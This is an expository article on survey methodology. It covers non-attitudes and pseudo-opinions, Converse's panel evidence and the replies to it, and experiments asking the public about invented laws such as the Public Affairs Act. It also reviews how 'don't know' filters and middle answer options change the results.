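# Answering Without an Opinion: Questions About Invented Issues, "Don't Know" Options and Views Formed on the Spot

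## What it means to answer without having an opinion

In survey research, a *non-attitude* is an answer to an opinion question from someone who had no view on the matter before being asked. The political scientist Philip Converse brought the idea into the study of public opinion in the 1960s, when he argued that much of the American electorate answered questions on long-running political controversies without holding any real belief about them. Researchers have disagreed ever since about how common such answers are, whether they mean anything, and how easy surveys should make it to say "don't know". The clearest cases come from questions about things that do not exist, since nobody can have had a view of them beforehand.

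Suppose an interviewer asks a retired bus driver whether Parliament should keep or repeal the Harbour Records Act, which does not exist. The driver has never heard of it and can say so. He can also guess from the name that the act means paperwork for dock companies, and answer "repeal" because he thinks companies have too much paperwork already. He can pick an answer at random because the interviewer is waiting and it feels rude not to reply. Or he can say whatever ends the question fastest, perhaps the last option he heard. Unless he admits his ignorance, the interviewer records only "keep" or "repeal", not how he chose it. Smith (1981), in the review *Nonattitudes*, adds that a respondent may mistake the invented thing for a real one, though Smith thought strict cases of this were rare.

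### Terms

A *fictitious-issue question* asks about a law, body or policy that the researchers made up. A *pseudo-opinion* is a substantive answer (for example, "keep" or "repeal" rather than "don't know") about something the respondent cannot know, such as an invented law. Nobody can observe a non-attitude directly, because it depends on what was in a person's head before the interview, but a pseudo-opinion is an observable sign of one.

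There are two competing explanations for these answers. On the *coin-flip account*, people without a view pick among the offered answers more or less at random. On the *imputed-meaning account*, they guess what the unfamiliar item is about and give their real view of that, as the bus driver does when he votes against paperwork. A related term, *constructed preference*, means a preference that a person forms when asked, from whatever comes to mind. It can be about something real, such as a new tax, and the person may go on holding it afterwards.

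An *unfiltered question*, such as "Should Parliament keep the act or repeal it?", offers only substantive answers, and the interviewer records "don't know" only if the respondent volunteers it or skips the question. A *no-opinion filter* is any wording that openly allows the respondent to have no view. A *quasi-filter* includes "don't know" or "no opinion" among the answers to the question itself. A *full filter* is a separate earlier question, such as "Do you have an opinion on the Harbour Records Act?", and only respondents who say yes are asked the main question. Researchers compare these forms with a *split-ballot experiment*, in which random parts of the sample get different versions.

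A *floater* is a person who gives an opinion when a question has no filter but says "don't know" when it has one. In a split-ballot experiment each respondent normally hears only one version, so researchers can estimate how many floaters there are but cannot identify them. If 60% take a side on the unfiltered form and 40% on the filtered one, floaters make up about 20% of the public.

### Converse's panel

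Converse's evidence came from a panel, a survey that interviews the same people more than once. The Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan asked a sample of Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The questions included whether the government in Washington should see to it that everyone who wants work can find a job, whether it should help towns build schools, and whether it should leave electric power and housing to private business.

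The totals for and against hardly moved over the four years. The individuals moved a great deal. On a typical question only about thirteen people in twenty came down on the same side in two successive interviews, where tossing coins would have produced ten. Across two years the correlation between a person's earlier and later answers ran from 0.3 to 0.5, as Smith reports. (A correlation of 0 means that the earlier answer gives no clue to the later one; a correlation of 1 means that it settles it.)

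Converse had two reasons to doubt that these people had simply changed their minds. First, real changes on that scale would have had to cancel out almost perfectly, on issue after issue, to leave the totals where they were. Second, the correlation between people's answers was typically as high over four years as over two, whereas real changes of mind would accumulate and lower it. If 30% of the public really switched sides in every two-year period, on a question with two equally popular answers, the correlation would be 0.4 after two years and 0.16 after four.

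Converse proposed that, on any given issue, some people hold a view that never changes and the rest have no view and answer at random each time. This became known as the "black-and-white model".

An example shows why the model fits. Suppose 1,000 people are asked a question with two answers. Of these, 400 hold fixed views, split evenly, and the other 600 flip a fair coin at every interview. About half of the coin-flippers, 300 people or 30% of the whole sample, will give a different answer the second time. About as many switch in one direction as in the other, so the totals stay at roughly 500 to 500. The correlation between the first and second answers is 0.4, the share of people with fixed views. These figures are the same whether the interviews are two weeks, two years or four years apart.

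The model also makes a more precise prediction about three interviews. The 300 people who changed sides between the first and the second must all be coin-flippers, so their second answers should not help predict their third. The 700 who did not change consist of the 400 with real views and 300 coin-flippers who gave the same answer twice by chance, so the correlation between their second and third answers should be 400/700, or 0.57. Converse tested this on the question about electric power and housing, where answers were least stable. His respondents could choose among several grades of agreement, so his predictions differed from those in the two-answer example. He expected correlations of 0.00 for the changers and 0.47 for the others, and found 0.004 and 0.49. He estimated that fewer than one American in five had a real opinion on that question. The model fitted the other issues less closely,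 and Converse supposed that a small number of people really were changing their minds on those.

### The measurement-error reply

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reexamined the same interviews and attributed the inconsistent answers to the questions. Achen argued that people do have opinions, and that the recorded answer is the opinion plus some error from vague wording and vague answer categories. The question about power and housing shows how this could happen. Someone who wants public power stations but privately built houses has two firm views that a single answer can't express, and may well agree one year and disagree the next. Once Achen had estimated the size of the error and allowed for it, nearly all the inconsistency disappeared.

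This reply is serious because the two accounts can produce the same data. If all 1,000 people held lasting views, evenly divided, but the interview recorded the wrong side about 18% of the time, the results would look the same on these measures as if 60% answered at random. Again, 30% would change sides between any two interviews, and the correlation would be 0.4 however far apart the interviews were. With only two possible answers, even the three-interview test cannot distinguish the accounts, because both predict a correlation of zero for the people who changed and 0.57 for those who did not.

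The two explanations differ on whose answers should change. If the wording is at fault, everyone's answers should wobble, whereas if missing opinions are at fault, the wobbling should be concentrated among people who don't care about the issue. Converse looked for respondents who had raised a controversy unprompted elsewhere in the interview, and found that their answers on it were much steadier, close to the steadiness of party loyalty, so the wording was evidently good enough for them. Achen tried to predict the size of each person's error and found only slight differences across the population. Converse's other comparison, with candidates for Congress, is weaker. He inferred that politicians' opinions were far more stable than the public's, but he had never re-interviewed the politicians, and they had answered differently worded questions, as both Achen and Smith point out.

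Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, were dissatisfied with both camps. They thought Converse's thesis too extreme for anything but highly abstract issues, and "measurement error" little more than another name for variation that nobody had explained. (Their own proposal was that most people carry conflicting ideas about most issues, and answer from the sample of them that comes to mind.)

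The most direct attempt to weigh the two accounts is Hill and Kriesi's *Classification by Opinion-Changing Behavior* (2001). It studied 669 Swiss people who answered questions on six policies to reduce pollution from cars at four points between December 1993 and autumn 1995, during a public debate over those policies. Hill and Kriesi kept Converse's two groups and added a third for people who changed position once and stayed there. Because a vacillator may look steady by luck, a person's answers can't show for certain which group they belong to. The statistical model instead estimates how large each group must be to produce the patterns in the data.

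| Policy | Stable view | Vacillating | One lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | 53% | 39% | 8% |
| CO2 tax | 40% | 53% | 7% |
| Large rise in the petrol price | 44% | 48% | 8% |
| Promotion of electric vehicles | 39% | 57% | 4% |
| Car-free zones | 58% | 40% | 2% |
| Parking restrictions | 37% | 58% | 5% |

Real changes of mind were rare, as Converse had thought. There were many vacillators, though well below the 80% he had once estimated for his own sample.

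Against Achen, Hill and Kriesi showed that vacillators' answers varied two to three times as much as those of people with stable views, which is hard to reconcile with his view that the same error affects everyone equally. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because their model sorts people into groups partly by how much their answers change, so some gap between the groups was inevitable. Against Converse, they showed that on five of the six policies vacillators were not equally likely to agree and disagree, as they would be if they answered by flipping a fair coin. On electric vehicles, about 70% of vacillators' answers agreed and 24% disagreed. Hill and Kriesi read this as ambivalence, meaning that these people had thoughts on the issue that inclined them weakly one way. But Converse had allowed that the coin might be biased, so the uneven split does not show what produced it.

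The Swiss study covered one subject in one country. Kiley (2021), in *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, a doctoral dissertation in sociology, applied the same approach to 544 questions from ten panel surveys, on religion, morality, race and family as well as politics. On some questions 70% or more of the respondents gave stable answers, on others more than 70% seemed to make up a new answer each time, and changing answers were more common overall. People with stable answers on one political issue tended to have them on other political issues, but not on religious ones. It now seems fairly safe to say that both pure accounts are wrong. On nearly any question some people hold a lasting view and others don't, and the same person can have a lasting view on abortion but not on trade.

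### Satisficing

An answer may also be poor because the person put little effort into it. Answering an opinion question carefully means working out what it is about, searching memory for relevant thoughts, combining them into a judgement and fitting that judgement to the answers on offer. *Satisficing* means giving an answer that will do, without that work. The economist Herbert Simon coined the word for decisions in general, and the psychologist Jon Krosnick later applied it to surveys, arguing that people satisfice more when the question is hard, when they find such thinking difficult, or when they have little motivation to get it right. A satisficer may take the first answer that sounds reasonable or agree with whatever the interviewer reads out. If there is a filter, "don't know" takes the least effort of all. Someone who says "don't know" may therefore be satisficing, and a little more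 thought would have brought out a view.

### What the panel could not settle

Smith complained that Converse's term was too loose to say what an answer contains when there was no view behind it. The term covers people who have no idea what the question refers to and people who understand it but do not care. It apparently also covers people who had never considered the matter but who, on hearing about it, take a position that truly reflects what they think. Only some of these answers are empty. With real controversies, a researcher can seldom tell them apart, because any given respondent may already have had a view. Nobody can already have a view on an invented law, so any pattern in the answers must come from the wording, from habits of answering, or from broader attitudes that the law's name happened to evoke.

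It is also unclear what a filter removes. Converse's panel used one in 1956 and 1960, when interviewers told people that not everyone was expected to have an opinion on everything and asked whether they had one before taking an answer. The unstable answers came from people who had said yes. If Converse was right about them, a great many non-attitudes can pass through a full filter.

A filter may also screen out people who do have thoughts on the issue. In 1956 and 1960, respondents could answer "not sure, it depends", and this answer made up about a third of the responses that took no side in 1956 and two-fifths in 1960. Most of the others were "no opinion". In a national survey on wind energy that Smith cites, the interviewers judged that 45% of the people who said "don't know" were torn between the alternatives. Others may say it out of shyness or politeness, or to finish the interview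 sooner. When a researcher adds a filter and fewer people take sides, the researcher can't tell from the drop alone whether those people had no view or had one and chose the easier answer.

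## The Public Affairs Act: asking Americans about a law that did not exist

Researchers were asking people about invented things before Converse published his work on non-attitudes. The best-known early case is the Metallic Metals Act, which Sam Gill made up and described in 1947 in *Tide*, an American advertising trade magazine. Gill asked people which of four statements came closest to their view of the act, and reported that about 70% chose one. "Don't know" was not among the four. The figures usually quoted are percentages of those who chose a statement, so they have to be multiplied by 0.7 to give percentages of everyone he asked.

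| Statement about the act | Of those who answered | Of everyone asked |
|---|---|---|
| A good move for the United States | 21% | 15% |
| A good thing, but one for the individual states | 59% | 41% |
| All right for foreign countries, but not needed here | 16% | 11% |
| Of no value at all | 4% | 3% |

The story changed as people retold it. Gizmodo's *The Metallic Metals Act Shows People Always Bluffed About Politics* reports that more than half of "the people surveyed" would leave the matter to the states, which was true only of those who gave an answer. An academic retelling lowers the share with an opinion to 60% and adds that most of them favoured the act. Whether they did depends on how one counts the largest group, who liked the idea but wanted the states to handle it. They could be counted as supporters or as opponents of a federal law. Gizmodo also treats "of no value at all" as the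 correct answer, but that is an opinion of the act, like the other three options. The correct answer, which Gill did not offer, was that the respondent had never heard of it.

Gill never said how many people he had asked, how he had chosen them or how hard he had pressed them to reply. The story reached later researchers largely through Stanley Payne's 1951 handbook, *The Art of Asking Questions*. *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) recounts that the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who ran their own test in the late 1970s, judged the story apocryphal. The 70% figure is not reliable enough to use as an estimate.

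Three of the four answers on Gill's list approve of the act in some form, and the most popular is a compromise. Smith, reviewing this kind of research, observed that some people answer without regard to the subject but still lean towards whatever sounds positive or safe. Gill's list could therefore have produced his results even if no respondent had thought about what the act's name meant.

A year earlier, the psychologist Eugene Hartley had published a study of prejudice among American college students. He asked them how close a contact they would accept with members of various nationalities and races, on a scale from marriage to keeping them out of the country. Hartley had made up three of the groups on his list, the Danireans, the Pireneans and the Wallonians. Many students rated them anyway, and those who were hostile to real groups tended to be hostile to the invented ones too. Smith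 counts this as imputed meaning, since the students knew nothing about the invented groups and answered according to how tolerant they were of foreigners in general.

Hartley's list also shows how hard it is to invent a name with no real associations. Wallonia is a region of Belgium, and "Pirenean" sounds like someone from the Pyrenees, so a few students may have had real people in mind.

### Repealing the act of 1975

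Neither study gave a usable figure for ordinary adults. George Bishop, Robert Oldendick, Alfred Tuchfarber and Stephen Bennett, at the University of Cincinnati, supplied one in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980). Interviewers telephoned a sample of people in the Cincinnati area and asked about the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which Congress had never passed. They told respondents that some people say the act should be repealed, and asked whether they agreed or disagreed.

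In a split-ballot experiment, some respondents heard this question unfiltered and others heard it only after a full filter. Without the filter, 33% took a side. With it, about one in ten did. *Other Problems with Polls*, a chapter of Dewey's introductory psychology textbook, gives the figure as "up to 10 percent". By the arithmetic of the last section, floaters made up about 23% of the public that the survey represented. The Cincinnati group later compared several filter wordings in a 1983 paper.

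Two in three respondents in the Cincinnati study declined to take a side even on the unfiltered question, which meant volunteering an answer that the interviewer had not offered. That is about as good a result as one could hope for from a question of that form. The share who did give an opinion, about one in three, was less than half of Gill's 70%. The result does not prove, as people often claim, that the public will say anything to a pollster.

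The one in ten who got past the filter are harder to excuse, because they had told the interviewer that they had an opinion on this law before she asked what it was. Converse's unstable respondents had also passed a filter, but some of them may have had real views that the wording garbled. Nobody had a real view of the Public Affairs Act, because it did not exist. A full filter of this kind therefore removed roughly two in three pseudo-opinions.

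People who give an opinion on an invented law may know a good deal about a real one, so this result does not mean that one in ten opinions in any filtered poll is empty. A question about an invented law tests only how people answer when they know nothing about the subject.

The question also implied two falsehoods, that a Public Affairs Act existed and that some people wanted to get rid of it. In ordinary conversation, it is reasonable to assume that someone who asks for your view of something is asking about something that exists. Anyone who wants to conclude from the 33% that the public is foolish has to allow for respondents who simply trusted the interviewer.

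It is less clear how such a respondent could then answer the question, because the title is so vague. An "Agricultural Trade Act" would at least suggest farming, whereas "public affairs" could refer to almost anything a government does. The word "repeal" is more helpful, because a person who thinks there are too many federal laws can agree to repeal one without knowing what is in it.

Smith considered a similar case involving a real policy, the minimum wage. A free-market conservative can oppose raising it without knowing its current level, because he is against minimum wages on principle. A staunch enough conservative could even oppose the rise without knowing what a minimum wage is, if he had heard that it was a socialist programme. Smith thought it fair to say that this second man had an attitude to government but none to the minimum wage. The same seems right for someone who would repeal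 the Public Affairs Act because Washington does too much. His opinion is real, but it is wrongly recorded as an opinion about the Act.

### From an invented law to real ones

Dewey then wonders how many people must give opinions on real issues they know very little about, if a third will give one on an imaginary issue. Smith's review has some evidence on this from surveys that tested people's knowledge as well as asking for their views.

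In a study published in 1956, Robert Ferber of the University of Illinois asked adults in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, about four issues and then about basic facts connected with them. Between 60% and 80% of respondents either did not know the facts or had them wrong. People who had them wrong gave opinions just as often as people who had them right. Among those who did not know a basic fact, between 62% and 83% gave an opinion anyway, depending on the issue. Among those who couldn't define a term used in the question, between 14% and 47% gave an opinion.

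The last group is the closest real counterpart to the people in Cincinnati, since they too were judging something they could not identify, and the Cincinnati figure of 33% falls near the middle of that group's range. The higher figures, for people who lacked a basic fact, mean less because they would include people like Smith's free-market conservative, who had a valid opinion.

A national Gallup survey from the late 1970s asked how important it was to balance the federal budget, and 96% had an opinion. The budget was in deficit at the time, but a quarter of the sample did not know whether it was balanced, and another 8% thought it was. Of those who called balancing it very important, 65% knew about the deficit, compared with 85% of those who called it unimportant. Smith guessed that people with no particular feelings about budgets took "important" to be the proper thing to say. If he was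 right, a good part of the apparent public concern about the deficit came from people giving the answer they thought was proper. Such answers are a worse problem for a pollster than random ones, because they all push the result the same way and look like a real majority. Random answers pull a result towards an even split, and a researcher who knows how many there are can allow for them.

### Pressure to answer

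Six years later, three of the four Cincinnati researchers ran a split-ballot experiment with three invented public affairs issues and then repeated it, in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues* (Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick, 1986). A single made-up name can have quirks of its own, as Hartley's Wallonians do, but a result that holds for three issues in two experiments is unlikely to be due to the choice of name. A substantial number of people again gave opinions. The researchers attributed this in large part to pressure to answer, which they traced to how the question was asked and how interviewers handled a "don't know".

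Without a filter, respondents have to volunteer that they have no view, a point already familiar from 1980.

Published questionnaires never show what an interviewer does when a respondent says "I don't really know about that one". She can write down "don't know" and move on, or she can repeat the question or ask which way the respondent leans. Survey organisations have a good reason to want a second try. Some people say "don't know" to gain a moment's thought, and others are shy, so asking again will often bring out a view that they really hold. Every "don't know" is also a gap in data that somebody has paid for. But a respondent who has no view takes the second try as a sign that his first reply was not good enough, because he can't know that the interviewer would say the same to anyone. On an invented issue, asking again can only produce a pseudo-opinion.

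Bishop and his colleagues also looked for an explanation in people's personalities, and the obvious candidate was the fear of looking ignorant. If that were the cause, people who hate admitting what they don't know should be more likely to give opinions on invented issues than people who are comfortable admitting it.

To measure readiness to admit ignorance, the researchers used at least one item from the Marlowe-Crowne Social Desirability Scale, a psychological questionnaire of statements about everyday conduct that respondents mark as true or false of themselves. Many of the statements describe admirable but rare behaviour, so a person who claims a great deal of it is probably trying to make a good impression. One is that the respondent doesn't at all mind admitting to not knowing something. Readiness to admit ignorance had little or no relationship with giving opinions on the invented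 issues.

This finding is useful but limited evidence. The scale assumes that people shade the truth when they describe themselves, and a person anxious to look good will claim to be happy to admit ignorance. People who bluff about laws may well bluff about their modesty too, and the item would then fail to identify them even if fear of looking ignorant were the whole cause. The finding does rule out the simple idea that one could identify these respondents in advance by asking them.

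How people answered the rest of the survey was a better predictor. Those who gave opinions on the invented issues were also more likely to give substantive answers to other questions. Some people seem to treat an interview as a task in which they should answer every question. This fits the idea of pressure quite well, because everyone faces the same pressure and some people yield to it more readily. It also gives some reason to doubt their answers to the real questions.

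People also report experiences they could not have had. Dewey reports that a magazine publisher showed respondents some articles and asked whether they had read any of them. About 20% said they had read at least one, although all the articles were scheduled for a coming issue and none had yet appeared. Some of these people may have been claiming a habit they thought they ought to have, as some survey respondents do with voting and library cards. Others may have confused an article with a similar one they had read. That mistake is much easier to make with magazine articles, most of which resemble some other article, than with an act that resembles nothing in particular.

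### Who gave an opinion

In both Cincinnati studies, Black respondents and people with less schooling were the most likely to take a side on the unfiltered questions. Men and younger people also answered more often in some versions, but these differences were small and inconsistent.

Better-educated people were more likely to say "don't know" about the Public Affairs Act, the reverse of the usual pattern in surveys. Smith's *Educated Don't Knows* reports that people who did not finish high school typically fail to answer ordinary survey questions two to three times as often as people who went to college. The gap is close to zero when the question is about the respondent's own life, such as how happy they are. It widens as the subject becomes more remote, and is among the widest for foreign affairs. From this pattern, one would expect the less educated to say "don't know" more often about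 a law that nobody has heard of, with the widest gap of all.

Smith thought the turning point could be seen coming in the answers to a question Schuman and Presser had asked Americans about whether Portugal's new military government was trying to move towards democracy or to hold on to power. Without a filter, "don't know" was still more common among the less educated, by 16 percentage points, but Smith considered this a small difference for such a hard question. Knowing more about the world had begun to matter less because hardly anybody knew enough to answer. With an invented law, such knowledge makes no difference, and people differ only in how they behave when they are ignorant.

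When the question had a filter, the education gap disappeared. On the Public Affairs Act, Smith found a difference of only about one percentage point between the least and most educated. In the 1986 experiments, none of the personal characteristics the researchers examined predicted who would answer a filtered question on any of the three issues.

Bishop and his colleagues explained the pattern by arguing that the less people know about a subject, the easier it is to confuse them and pressure them into giving an opinion. Smith listed similar possibilities. Less educated people might be more likely to confuse the invented law with a real one, more willing to guess at its meaning, or under more pressure to hide what they took to be their own ignorance.

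The filter helps somewhat in choosing among these explanations. If schooling protected people by helping them see that the law was fake, or at least that they had never heard of it, the gap should have survived with or without a filter. Instead, it disappeared when the interviewer invited everyone to say they had no idea. This suggests that the advantage of better-educated respondents was mostly the confidence to say so uninvited.

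An objection to this reasoning is that when only about one person in ten answers, groups have little room to differ, and a survey of ordinary size could easily miss a gap of three or four points. Smith's one-point figure makes a large gap unlikely there, but it comes from a single question.

The racial difference is much less well explained. In their 1980 paper, the Cincinnati researchers speculated that Black respondents might be trying to save face by not admitting ignorance to a white interviewer. They gave no figures on who the interviewers were but implied that most were white and middle class. The 1986 study makes the face-saving explanation slightly less plausible, since people who said they minded admitting ignorance were no more likely to answer. The gap disappeared when a filter was used, which is consistent with face-saving but equally consistent with any other pressure that a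 filter relieves. Testing the explanation would require an experiment that randomly assigned Black and white interviewers to respondents.

The form of a question affects whose answers end up in the result. An unfiltered question about a subject nobody knows collects a disproportionate number of pseudo-opinions from people with little schooling. On a real but difficult question, less educated people say "don't know" far more often, and Smith warned that a researcher who drops everyone without an opinion ends up describing a public that is better educated than the real one. A filter can fix the first problem, but it increases the number of people who drop out and so may well worsen the second. Smith still preferred filtered questions for invented and very obscure subjects, because everybody, whatever their schooling, should answer "don't know" to those, and the filtered form comes much closer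 to that result.

### Adding a president's name

The Cincinnati question left respondents to guess what the act might be about and who might want it repealed. In 1995 *The Washington Post* asked the question again, telling some respondents that President Clinton wanted the act repealed and others that the Republicans in Congress did. Respondents' answers followed their party loyalties.

YouGov repeated the exercise for HuffPost in 2013, replacing Clinton with Barack Obama. Jones, in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*, reports that 39% of Republicans opposed the repeal when told that Obama favoured it. A British rerun, which attributed the idea only to unnamed politicians of one party or the other, produced a similar but weaker pattern. Jones suggests that the Americans may have reacted more strongly partly because the question named a particular person.

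A Republican who had never heard of the act could still reason his way to an answer. He disagrees with Obama about most laws and has been told that Obama wants to repeal this one, so he concludes that it is probably worth keeping. People judge real bills in the same way, and they are often right to, since few have time to read legislation and a party's position is a fair guide to what its supporters would think if they did. The reasoning fails here only because Obama had no position on the act. The man's answer accurately reflects his view of Obama but gives no information about the act.

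Random guessing alone cannot explain these results, because people who chose at random would split the same way whichever politician's name they heard, and Democrats would split like Republicans. The reruns are weaker evidence about the original question, though, because the pollsters in 1995 and 2013 gave the act a meaning, whereas people in Cincinnati had to supply any meaning themselves. The labelled versions show that people will use a clue when they get one, but not that the 33% in Cincinnati had found one in the words "public affairs".

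If a label only sorted people who would have answered anyway, the share of Republicans on one side could never be larger than the share who would have taken either side without the label. In Cincinnati, 33% of the whole sample took a side without a label. In 2013, with Obama's name attached, 39% of Republicans took the same side. This suggests that the president's name drew opinions from people who would otherwise have said they didn't know, but the comparison is rough. The surveys were more than thirty years apart, one covered a single metropolitan area and the other the whole country, and party subgroups in a poll are small.

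Jones asks, about polls in general, whether voters back a policy because they like it or because they like the party that proposes it. For a real bill, a pollster can try to find out by naming the sponsor to only half of the sample, but many people in the other half will already know whose bill it is. The Public Affairs Act avoided this problem because it did not exist, so respondents could not know who wanted to repeal it until the pollster told them.

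## Two obscure bills in America and Britain: do the answers mean anything?

The Cincinnati question was a poor test of whether people guess what an unfamiliar law is about, because "public affairs" could mean almost anything. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, the sociologists who thought the Metallic Metals Act apocryphal, asked about bills with more informative titles. In *Public Opinion and Public Ignorance* (1980), they reported asking a national sample of Americans about the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978 and the Monetary Control Act, two real bills so obscure that hardly anyone outside Congress could have heard of them.

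In the unfiltered form of the question, the interviewer said that Congress had been considering the act and asked whether the respondent favoured or opposed its passage. Between 26% and 31% took a side, according to Tom Smith's review. The other form added "or do you not have an opinion on that issue?", and the share fell to around one in ten. This quasi-filter cut the share about as far as the full filter in Cincinnati did, though the two surveys covered different populations and acts.

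The pattern by schooling was also the same as in Cincinnati. Without a filter, less educated people answered more often. With a filter, the gap between the least and most educated was 1.6 percentage points on monetary control and 0.1 on agricultural trade, by Tom Smith's figures. The near-zero gap on the Public Affairs Act could have been an accident of that question, but this is less likely given the similar gaps on the other two.

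### The case against the coin flip

Schuman and Presser had three reasons for thinking that these people had not simply answered at random. Supporters of the Agricultural Trade Act outnumbered its opponents, people's answers were related to their confidence in the government, and respondents' remarks showed them treating the title as a real subject and working out what it might be. Schuman and Presser concluded that people guess wrongly what the act is and then "answer reasonably in their own terms about the constructed object".

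The uneven split is the weakest of these. It appeared on only one of the two acts, since opinion on the Monetary Control Act divided evenly, as tosses of a fair coin would. Converse had also allowed for a biased coin, which can produce any split.

The link with confidence in government is better evidence. If people answered at random, even with one answer more likely than the other, those who trust the government should favour the act as often as those who don't. But some respondents agree with most of what an interviewer puts to them. They may say that they favour the act and have confidence in the government without any idea what the act is about, and enough of them would produce the same correlation.

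The remarks are direct evidence of guessing, but only among people who thought aloud. Respondents who chose blindly had nothing to remark on, so we can't tell from the remarks how many people guessed at a meaning and how many chose blindly.

Smith thought many respondents reasoned that they supported programmes to curb inflation, that the Monetary Control Act sounded like one, and that they therefore supported the act. Their attitude to inflation was real and their logic was sound, but they were wrong about the act, which dealt with the regulation of banks. Unlike the invented Public Affairs Act, the Monetary Control Act was a live proposal, so a member of Congress who read the poll would have taken a wish to curb inflation as support for a banking law.

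### The same titles in Britain

In August 2006 Sturgis and Smith (a different Smith) asked the British public about bills with the same two titles, but this time the bills did not exist. They preferred invented bills because researchers can only assume that respondents have never heard of an obscure real bill.

The polling company Ipsos MORI interviewed people in person, as part of a regular survey on many subjects. Interviewers went to 210 parliamentary constituencies across mainland Britain and found ten people in each who together matched the population on age, sex, housing and work. This gave about 2,100 people, or roughly 1,000 for each bill. The sample covered the country well, but it was not random.

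Respondents were randomly assigned to four groups. Two groups heard that Parliament was considering the Monetary Control Bill, and two that it was considering the Agricultural Trade Bill. For each bill, one group said how interested they were in politics before hearing about the bill, and the other group afterwards. Interviewers had already asked everyone which party they would vote for and how confident they were as a person. They ended with a three-question quiz on politics.

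The answer options also differed from the American ones. Schuman and Presser had offered a choice between favouring and opposing. Sturgis and Smith wanted a format that pollsters use, so their interviewers handed people a card with five answers, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", with "neither support nor oppose" in the middle. "Don't know" was not on the card, but if people volunteered it or said they had never heard of the bill, the interviewer recorded that and did not press them.

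Interviewers then told the respondents who had admitted not knowing about the bill that it did not exist and that the question was part of a study of survey methods. They did not tell those who had given an opinion, because Sturgis and Smith thought the news would embarrass them.

| | Monetary Control Bill | Agricultural Trade Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Took a side | 15% | 11% |
| How they divided | two to one in favour | evenly |
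| How Americans had divided | evenly | more in favour |
| Labour supporters, compared with others | less favourable, but possibly by chance | more favourable |
| Greater claimed interest in politics | more likely to take a side | much more likely to take a side |
| Greater political knowledge | less likely, but possibly by chance | less likely to take a side |
| Greater self-confidence | more likely to take a side | no clear effect |

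### Counting the middle answers

The British appeared less than half as willing as the Americans to judge a bill they could not know about. Sturgis and Smith acknowledged that the reason might be cultural, but they suspected that the difference came from the middle answer, which between a fifth and a quarter of respondents chose. Adding these respondents to those who took a side gives 35% to 40% on monetary control and 31% to 36% on agricultural trade, close to the American figure of a third.

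The match may be a coincidence, given the different countries and decades, so it does not settle whether they belong in the total. But there is some reason to think that a middle answer attracts people who would otherwise have taken a side. In experiments on other subjects, Schuman and Presser found that offering one drew people about equally from both sides and lowered the share of "don't know" by only about two points. However, those middle answers were real positions, such as keeping the marijuana laws as they were, whereas "neither support nor oppose" is literally true of a person who has never heard of the bill.

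*Middle alternatives revisited*, a later British paper, reports the most direct evidence on what people mean when they answer "neither". In spring 2008 Ipsos MORI asked 3,113 people one of three questions, on the European Commission, nanotechnology or genetically modified food. Interviewers asked anyone who answered "neither" whether they had no real opinion on the issue or an opinion "right in the middle", and wrote down any other reason in the person's own words. Only 13% to 25% said they were in the middle. Once coders had sorted the other reasons, between three quarters and nine tenths of the "neither" answers came from people with no opinion.

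The lack of a "don't know" option on the card apparently does not explain why these people chose "neither". In October 2008 the researchers added the option for half of a new sample, on two of the three subjects, and the share of "neither" answers did not change on either. Some respondents evidently prefer an answer that makes them look as if they have weighed the matter, even when they could choose "don't know". The people who hid their lack of opinion in this way also claimed more interest in politics or science than those who said "don't know", although on nanotechnology the difference could have been due to chance.

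The two totals are useful for different purposes. About a third of the British sample did not say that they had never heard of the bill, and this is the fair figure to compare with the American one. But only 15% and 11% claimed to be for or against it. The middle group expressed no view of the bill, so it seems wrong to say they gave a pseudo-opinion. It would be just as wrong to count them as neutral, as analysts do with the same answer in an ordinary poll.

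### How the parties divided

The British results are a better test than the American ones of whether respondents agree out of habit. The monetary control bill had twice as many supporters as opponents, while the agricultural trade bill had equal numbers of each. A habit of agreeing should have pushed both towards support. The Americans had leaned the other way round on the two titles, so nothing in the wording made one bill more attractive in both countries.

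Sturgis and Smith thought that respondents had connected each title to something in the news. Labour supporters were more likely than others to back the Agricultural Trade Bill. Aid and debt relief for poor countries were prominent issues in Britain at the time, and the left generally favours both, so a Labour voter who thought the bill was about them would support it. Labour supporters were less likely than others to back the Monetary Control Bill, perhaps because its title suggested a squeeze on public spending.

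This is plausible, but Sturgis and Smith had not predicted which party would favour which bill, and they called their explanations speculative. Labour was in government in 2006, so its supporters could have backed the trade bill because they assumed their own side had drafted it, much as Americans later followed the president's name on the Public Affairs Act. That loyalty should have made them favour the monetary bill too, and they did not. But the difference on the monetary bill was small enough to be chance, so it is not strong evidence for the guessing account.

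The numbers are also small, since 11 per cent of about 1,000 people is roughly 110 opinions on the trade bill, to be divided among the parties. Interviewers had asked every respondent how they would vote just before raising the bill, which may well have made people rely on their party more than they would in a survey that began with something else.

On the trade bill, supporters of the two main parties were also more likely to take a side at all than non-voters, undecided people and supporters of smaller parties. There was no such difference on the monetary bill. Six characteristics helped to predict who would answer on agricultural trade, but only two did on monetary control. Sturgis and Smith suggested that "monetary control" means different things to different people, so any pattern cancels out. That could be right, but the imputed-meaning account then fits both a clear pattern and the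 lack of one, so results like these can't count heavily in its favour. As a remedy, Sturgis and Smith proposed varying the questions that come before an invented issue and asking people afterwards what they had taken it to mean.

### Interest and knowledge

In the British study, how interested people said they were in politics had the strongest influence on whether they took a side, as distinct from which side they took. On the Agricultural Trade Bill, each step up the scale of claimed interest raised the odds of taking a side by about 150%. Someone with a 5% chance of taking a side would have about a 12% chance one step up the scale and about a 25% chance two steps up.

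The effect was larger when the question on interest came first, though the difference between the two orders was clear only for the trade bill. Someone who has just told an interviewer that he is very interested in politics finds it awkward to admit that he has never heard of a bill before Parliament. If the question about the bill comes first, he may tone down his claim of interest, as people did in earlier American experiments after a run of hard factual questions. Many political surveys ask about interest near the beginning, and Sturgis and Smith warned that this may lead to more empty answers to later questions.

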